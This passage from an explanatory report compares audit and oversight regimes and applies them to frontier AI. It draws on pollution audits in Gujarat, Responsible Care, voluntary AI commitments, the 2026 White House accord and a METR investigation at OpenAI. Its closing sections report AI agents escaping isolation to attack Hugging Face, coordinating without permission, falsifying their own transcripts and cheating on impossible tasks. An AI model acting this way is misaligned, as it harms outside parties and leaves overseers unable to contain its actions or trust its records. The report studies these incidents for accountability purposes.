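Our lender could object that its applications contain private financial details and that its model is a trade secret. Even black-box access carries some risk, because someone who submits enough queries can reconstruct a model. Cen and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries.

For deeper access, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run tests through a remote interface without copying the model. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. The mock data doesn't distort the results, because they come from the real system. But it is still hard to design an interface that is flexible enough for auditors without revealing enough to rebuild the model.

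Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site work costs more, and it is unclear whether a company could hold visiting auditors to secrecy as effectively as its own staff. The company can also still choose which files to put in the room, so the auditor needs the right to ask for others.

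Zaccour and colleagues argue that the EU's data protection regulation should not prevent audits. It requires personal data to be limited to what is necessary, but also to be adequate for its purpose. In a plain-language summary of their study, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), they recommend that organisations publish totals for each group and give auditors secure access to complete, real records. The totals would reveal a gap like our lender's at little risk to applicants, and the records would let an auditor investigate it.

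### Proving which model the auditor tested

None of these arrangements stops a lender from passing an audit with one model and then using another. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution from cryptography that has two steps. First, the lender publishes a commitment, which is a code computed from its model. The code does not reveal the model, but it prevents the lender from later claiming that the code came from a different one. Second, the lender supplies zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without disclosing the private information in it. The lender could use them to prove to the auditor that the committed model produced the test results, and to each later applicant that the same model made their decision.

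Even sound proofs of this kind can mislead, because they cover only the cases in the test. If the lender knew those cases before it fixed its model, a pass may not hold for new applicants. Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published schemes were at least partly open to this problem. The remedy is for the lender to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases. This rules out public test sets and makes it risky to reuse old ones, so every audit needs new data.

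Godinot and colleagues warn that such proofs can require a lot of computing and need the company's active cooperation. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor must then trust its manufacturer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) demonstrated zero-knowledge auditing on a financial risk model but left industry trials for future work. Proving how a company trained its model is harder still, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes that work as at the prototype stage. One system in the survey can prove that a company trained a decision tree, a simple type of model, under a fairness constraint. These methods are therefore more realistic for a small loan model than for a frontier language model.

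*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) argues that the model's owner should pay to produce the evidence, because the owner benefits from a certificate and the auditor can check the proof without trusting the owner. But someone must still choose the test cases and the pass mark.

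## Pollution audits in Gujarat: a randomised trial of who pays the auditor

Better access and cryptographic proofs make it harder for a company to mislead its auditor, but they don't help if the auditor misleads everyone else to keep the client. The strongest evidence on how to prevent that comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen half of a group of factories. Because the choice was random, later differences between the two halves are good evidence of what the new rules caused.

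### Readings just below the limit

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and sample the plant's air emissions and wastewater. No auditing firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

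Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The auditors' readings for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported a figure between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. These readings could have been accurate, because a plant may clean up just enough to comply, or a regulator may set a limit that most plants can just meet. To check, Duflo and colleagues sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at the same places. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. The colleges found that 59% of readings were above the limit, compared with 7% in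 the auditors' reports.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Plants may have caused some of this gap by running cleaner on the day of the audit, since they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were. But cleaner running would not explain why the auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges did. Invented readings could explain this, because an auditor who makes up a figure just below the limit saves the cost of measuring, whether the plant is dirty or clean.

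### The four changes

The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers gave each plant a randomly chosen auditor, whom the plant had to use.
2. **Payment.** A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
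3. **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings for that pollutant. If an auditor reported 140, the college found 200 and the standard deviation was 60, the score would be (140 − 200) ÷ 60, or −1. They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out, so the bonus discouraged consistent bias towards the client more than it discouraged careless work.

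### Honest reports and cleaner plants

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Who took the reading | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 73% | 39% |
| Engineering college | 19% | 14% |

Some auditing firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. So even if better auditors joined the scheme, that can't explain the whole result.

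When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules than at plants in the control group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre the economists are affiliated with, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollution. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution and the rise in the share of readings within the legal limit were both too small to distinguish from chance.

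The plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the control group. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had long records of violations. Even so, the evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how far pollution fell.

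The researchers put the costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which change mattered

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants received all of them together. Auditors in the reformed group were paid from a different source, earned nearly twice the usual fee, and knew that someone might check their work. The trial therefore does not prove that changing who pays the auditor is enough.

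The evidence is weaker for two parts of the reform, pay for accuracy and rechecks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell gradually during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when pay for accuracy began. But the timing was not randomised, and the number of auditing firms in the scheme rose from 18 to 27 in the same year. Auditors in the control group also seemed to report more accurately after a college had rechecked one of their clients.

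Duflo and colleagues argue persuasively that the parts of the reform depend on each other, but the trial did not test this. Without checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some checking. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work has a reason to invent readings.

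Gujarat extended a version of the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so officials cannot choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, says academic auditors recheck the auditors' work. Neither organisation mentions a bonus for accuracy in the state-wide scheme or reports whether the scheme has matched the trial's results. 3ie attributes the reform partly to broad agreement, even among the plants and auditors, that the old system was not working.

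### Labour auditors in factories

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory against a respected labour standard only weeks earlier.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, controlling for factors such as team size. The audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations.

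| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | About 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, not all men | About 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, not all men | 7% more |

Auditors who had worked longer at the auditing company also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. Unannounced visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

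The effect of payment is in the same direction as in Gujarat but looks much smaller, although the two studies measured different things. One possible reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so suppliers had less power over the auditor than plants in Gujarat did. The supplier study was not an experiment, and nobody repeated the inspections, so a higher count of faults may mean that an auditor was more thorough, or only that the auditor recorded minor faults that a colleague would have ignored.

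### Financial auditors after Enron

In finance, the United States let companies keep paying their own auditors but began inspecting the auditors. The energy company Enron had paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and its accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues report that many people partly blame the audit failure on Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client. Auditors reviewed one another's work until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body with legal powers to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies.

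Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors trusted company accounts more after the inspections began. They measured how far share prices moved when a company's earnings differed from analysts' forecasts, since a surprise of a given size should move the price more if investors believe the figures. The response rose by almost 20%, so a surprise that once raised a share price by 2% would now raise it by about 2.4%.

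Congress had changed many other rules in the same law, which makes the cause hard to isolate. For the large auditors, the researchers used foreign companies listed in the United States as a comparison, since the board was not yet inspecting those companies' auditors. Small auditors provided a cleaner test because the board phased in their inspections over three years, mostly at different times from the other new rules. Investors' responses increased in this test too.

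This is evidence about whether investors trust audits, and they can trust a poor one. Critics have called the board slow and secretive, and said that its inspections led to more paperwork rather than better audits. Two of the study's three authors had also held research or advisory posts at the board, though it did not fund the work. Raji and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2016 study by Lamoreaux, which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect. The second group mostly audited foreign companies, so other differences between countries may have contributed. Together, the studies suggest that inspection can improve audits even when the auditee still pays.

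### How far the results apply to AI

An AI auditor who wants repeat business is tempted to favour the client, just as pollution auditors in Gujarat were. The Gujarat remedy is harder to apply to AI audits because it relied on a second team being able to measure the same thing in the same way.

Among AI audits, those of hiring and lending are the best suited to Gujarat-style rechecks. A second auditor could recalculate a random fifth of all published impact ratios from the employers' records. This would be easier than the engineering colleges' rechecks of pollution readings, because past decisions don't change from week to week. Employers would have to keep those records, which Barcelona's job service often had not done. The rules would also have to specify which groups to count, which New York's auditors disagreed about. A cluster of ratios just above 0.8 would be a useful warning sign but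 not proof of cheating, since vendors such as pymetrics design their models to pass that threshold.

For a frontier model, there may be no agreed figure to check, as there is for a chimney's emissions. Two competent teams testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack might choose different tasks and reach different answers. A bonus for matching the second team's results could then reward auditors for guessing its methods. The second team could still do a more limited check by rerunning some of the auditor's own tests on the same version of the model. This would expose invented results but not a badly chosen test.

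The trial also relied on having hundreds of similar plants, which let the researchers compare auditors' average errors and swap one auditor for another. This would be harder with frontier AI developers, because there are only a few and each takes time to understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. But longer assignments make auditors more familiar with their clients, and familiarity was associated with fewer recorded violations in the labour audits.

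Honest audits also need consequences to change behaviour. In Gujarat, pollution fell mainly at the plants most at risk of penalties from the regulator. New York City's hiring law sets no penalty for a poor impact ratio, so more honest audits there might inform the public without leading any employer to change its software.

### Other ways to pay for audits

A company that pays in advance, as pymetrics did, still chooses its auditor. A levy would go further by having every company in the industry pay into a common fund, which would pay the auditors. Raji and colleagues see significant benefits in such a fund for AI. The fee would be hard to set because nobody has a price list for examining a frontier model, whereas the researchers in Gujarat could work theirs out from the regulator's own charges for sampling. A fee that is too low would bring back cheap audits with invented results. If a handful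 of developers supplied most of the money, they might also have enough political influence to keep the fund small. The Gujarat trial offers little guidance on this because the plants did not fund its pool.

Under public assignment, the audited company still pays, at a fixed price, but no longer chooses its auditor. India adopted random assignment nationally in August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, objects that a government official's findings override the auditor's when the two conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audits. Assignment can replace a company's influence with an official's, which is a particular worry when the government owns the company or depends on its products. Random assignment also works poorly if only two or three firms are competent to do the audit.

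Insurers have a financial reason to want the truth, since they pay when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require their AI suppliers to carry explicit cover for AI risks, and want insurers to help fund checks on audit quality. But insurers care about claims, and an applicant whom a biased tool rejects may never find out and so never sue. A catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay. Insurers can also exclude AI from their policies, and some have asked regulators for permission to do so.

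Customers could pay instead, as brands do in many labour audits. This works best when a hidden fault would harm the customer. An employer that buys hiring software has less reason to want a thorough audit, because an unfavourable one could be used against it in a discrimination case. Each customer of a vendor would also have a reason to wait for another to pay.

The remaining option is to let auditees pay their auditors but have a separate body inspect the auditors' work, as the United States did after Enron. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for frontier AI. It would need a standard for judging that work. In finance, detailed accounting rules existed long before the inspections began.

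## Voluntary commitments by AI companies and the record of self-regulation

A court ordered the audits in Gujarat. Since 2023, frontier AI developers in the United States have instead operated mostly under voluntary commitments, which they can revise or withdraw.

Companies can keep these promises without reducing harm. Suppose a developer promises to let outside experts attack each new model before release. If the experts find that the model is good at planning cyberattacks and the developer releases it anyway, the developer has kept its promise without making anyone safer. Researchers can use documents to show that companies comply, but to show that compliance reduces harm, they also need a measure of the harm and a comparison, ideally with similar companies that promised nothing. There is some evidence on whether AI companies comply but very little on whether compliance reduces harm, so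 the best evidence on harm comes from the chemical industry.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons, share information about risks, protect their model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made audio and images, report on what their models can do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

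There was no penalty for breaking a promise and no system for monitoring the companies. The July version also covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so a company that stayed behind its rivals might never have released a model it covered. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already made the White House commitments, and the others included Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Each company would decide for itself what level of risk was intolerable. It promised to publish that level in a safety framework, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below it.

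### How the companies scored on the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

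The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people recognise AI-made audio and images | 92% | Eight of the 16 companies did not develop audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
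| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had suitable arrangements with the government |
| Testing for dangers | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger listed |
| Applying AI to major social problems | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

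Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this area because it counts Palantir as meeting none of the three indicators in one place and all three in another, but the area ranks last on either figure. The best result partly reflects automatic passes for companies that made no audio or images. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%.

These scores measure what companies published, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security could have scored zero because it kept its methods secret, which may be sensible. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

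Some points were also easy to earn. One commitment was simply to "protecting children", and the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta received the point because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The point is evidence that Meta took a relevant step, but not that children were safer.

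The study also does not show what the commitments changed. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that, about six months after making a promise, companies publish a report stating what they did and whether it was new.

### Later scorecards and revised safety policies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the lower average does not necessarily mean the same companies became more secretive.

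The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies scored above a D on preparing to control AI systems that surpass human abilities. The grades rest partly on the panel's judgement, but like the other two scorecards, they show large differences between companies that had made similar promises.

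Companies have also missed or loosened commitments of their own:

- **xAI** had only a draft safety framework when the Seoul deadline arrived in February 2025. It then missed its own target of May for a final version, which it published in August.
- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first account of the model's safety tests about three weeks later. Google called the initial release experimental.
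- **OpenAI** revised its safety policy in April 2025 so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said that it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.
- **Anthropic** had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to do so alone, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones in the lead.

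A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise, but one that loosens a rule before having to obey it can truthfully say that it has always followed its policy. Anyone scoring compliance therefore has to compare each version of the policy with the previous one, as well as the company's conduct with the current version.

AI companies sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026. But the next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

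### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

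1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company verifies that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An outside check.** An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
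4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff and both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it is not legally enforceable. The text leaves open whether the four steps could become law. Trump's adviser David Sacks described the accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

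The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by adding an outside check on whether companies keep their promises. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which has no legal duty under the accord to act on the findings. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but did not explain what they could do if a company ignored its auditor.

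*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that leading developers already had controls of the kind described in the first layer, and that those controls had sometimes failed. An OpenAI model had bypassed the mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and breached the AI company Hugging Face. Before the accord, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. A company could have the required controls and still cause the harm they were meant to prevent. If a future scorecard only checked whether the controls existed, these companies would score well for measures that predate the accord.

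The public may also learn little about how the government judges these models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release but had no plans to publish it. Only selected companies would know the details. After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended the opposite approach of wording promises precisely and letting the public verify them.

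### Who counts as an independent auditor

In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. A developer might hire a firm to check controls that the firm helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

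Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and stricter entry rules would probably bring it business. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor makes a similar case and says a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. These interests are a good reason to be sceptical of any accreditation scheme the auditors favour, but they do not weaken the basic criticism, since Gujarat's auditors were nominally independent too.

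Stricter definitions were available before the companies signed. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations endorsed AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, a frontier developer may not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or tie the evaluator's pay to the findings. The evaluator must control what it writes, and must disclose its methods, its access and the terms of its work. The letter also calls for each company to have several evaluators, who should be free to say where they disagree.

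After signing the accord, Anthropic published its own definition in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It named the non-profits METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Accenture had formed a partnership with Anthropic in 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. A firm that large may not depend on the income, which would satisfy Anthropic's test, but the partnership could still count as "other significant commercial business" under the Forum's test. The accord lets each company choose between such tests.

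### What Responsible Care did to pollution

The chemical industry provides better evidence on whether promises reduce harm, because US law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they had promised to cut them. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Its main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

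The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no target for emissions. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without stating how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the results. When King and Lenox wrote, the industry's trade association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

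King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they divided the pounds released of each chemical by the size of spill that would trigger an emergency report:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ pounds that trigger a report)

Any arsenic spill of one pound or more required emergency action, while the limit for isopropyl alcohol was 5,000 pounds. A plant that released 20 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 20 ÷ 1 + 10,000 ÷ 5,000 = 22. King and Lenox estimated the usual score for a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry. If the usual score was 15, this plant was dirtier than expected. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year.

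Firms that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to join, as were large firms and those with well-known names. The heavier polluters may have joined because they had the most to learn, or because they wanted a respectable label to protect them despite their poor records. King and Lenox call the second possibility a "smoke screen", because membership makes good and bad performers look alike to the public.

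Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants of their type. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all differences between firms that stayed constant over time. However, this stricter test could estimate the effect of membership only from the relatively few firms that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme slowed members' improvement, but better evidence that the programme did not speed it up.

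Weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period, but that total alone could be misleading as a measure of Responsible Care's success. After 1990, members continued to improve at about their old pace, while non-members improved faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by turning the public's attention to the firms outside it. Other pressures on the industry could also explain the change.

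The study relied on emissions data that plants reported themselves. If members reported more fully than others at the start, they would have looked dirtier than they were. The study also did not measure accidents or worker safety, which the codes covered.

Later research suggests that this omission matters. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, by the same economists, estimated that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible explanation is that an explosion badly harms the company, whereas routine pollution mostly harms other people. If so, self-regulation works best where a company already has a strong private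 reason to act.

In the 2000s the association made outside certification compulsory. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, called the programme's evolution "remarkable" and praised its mandatory compliance and auditing. Certification can show whether a company follows the management system it promised to adopt, but it would reduce emissions only if following that system does. The data in all three studies end before the change, so they cannot show whether certification reduced emissions.

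### The case for voluntary promises

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. The companies undertook the 2023 commitments immediately, whereas a law would have had to pass Congress. Sixteen days after signing the accord, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The accord may not have caused this, though, because Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment earlier that month.

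Voluntary commitments can also spread good practices. Eight companies in the 2023 study made audio or image models, and six of them sat on the steering committee of a coalition that develops a shared technical standard for labelling the origin of content. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74% on the 2023 commitments, against 41% for the other signatories. The Forum's published guidance may have helped, but its members are also the largest developers and have the most staff to write public reports. Wang and colleagues think the first companies to sign scored well because their practices already fitted the commitments, and the same may be true of the Forum's members.

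Another argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can test different methods before a legislature chooses one, and can use the same method in several countries. The accord's reference to future laws fits this view. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was intended to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can create the illusion of action when nothing has changed. Legislators who mistake such a promise for action could delay the law it was meant to prepare for.

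Companies also have an incentive to leave self-regulation to others. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Each company can therefore save money by neglecting its promises while benefiting from the reputation its rivals maintain. Because there are so few frontier AI developers, they may find it easier to watch one another than chemical firms did. But trade associations have limited power to punish their members, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to do to one another.

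King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body. In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute too had few members, and regulation protected them from much of the usual competition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed it. Twice the institute passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need outsiders who know enough to judge each company and can impose a penalty. The accord provides for knowledgeable outsiders, if companies choose their auditors well, but not for penalties.

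It will be hard to tell whether the accord reduces harm, even if every signatory complies. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions data and more than a thousand firms outside the programme. But most leading US developers have signed the accord, which leaves few similar companies for comparison, and much of what the public knows about their models' break-ins comes from the companies' own disclosures. A signatory that monitors its models carefully may also find and report more incidents than one that does little monitoring. To make a comparison like King and Lenox's, researchers would need consistent reports from every developer, including those that made no commitments.

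## METR at OpenAI and Anthropic: outside reviews of frontier developers

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders examine internal records of how their models behave. The main outsider was METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. METR published findings unavailable elsewhere and publicly disagreed with Anthropic, but the companies controlled much of what it could see or publish.

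### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked with them under contract. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six because OpenAI invited them back twice. They published their report on 26 August.

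The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for the records they wanted. They also could not query the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set could have left out agents that communicated with the attackers but did something else. After the investigators pointed out this set's limits, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main communication channel. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 different transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages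 and files that the agents had exchanged.

The investigators had both kinds of record, so they could check whether OpenAI had left anything out. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had small gaps, so the set captured only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel. At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler tampering.

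### What the investigation left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier training incidents, which went back to May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day.

Within those dates, the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, their collaboration and their attempts at concealment. They closely matched questions that METR had recently proposed for investigations of this kind. But three other topics from METR's proposal were missing:

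- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose during training, and how to correct it

The agreement also ruled out judging OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The report therefore describes what the agents did, but does not assess whether OpenAI should have prevented it or has since fixed the problem.

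OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators found that it had. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete as instructed, and agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. This finding can help prevent another incident, but the question was also the one most likely to shift some of the responsibility away from OpenAI's models.

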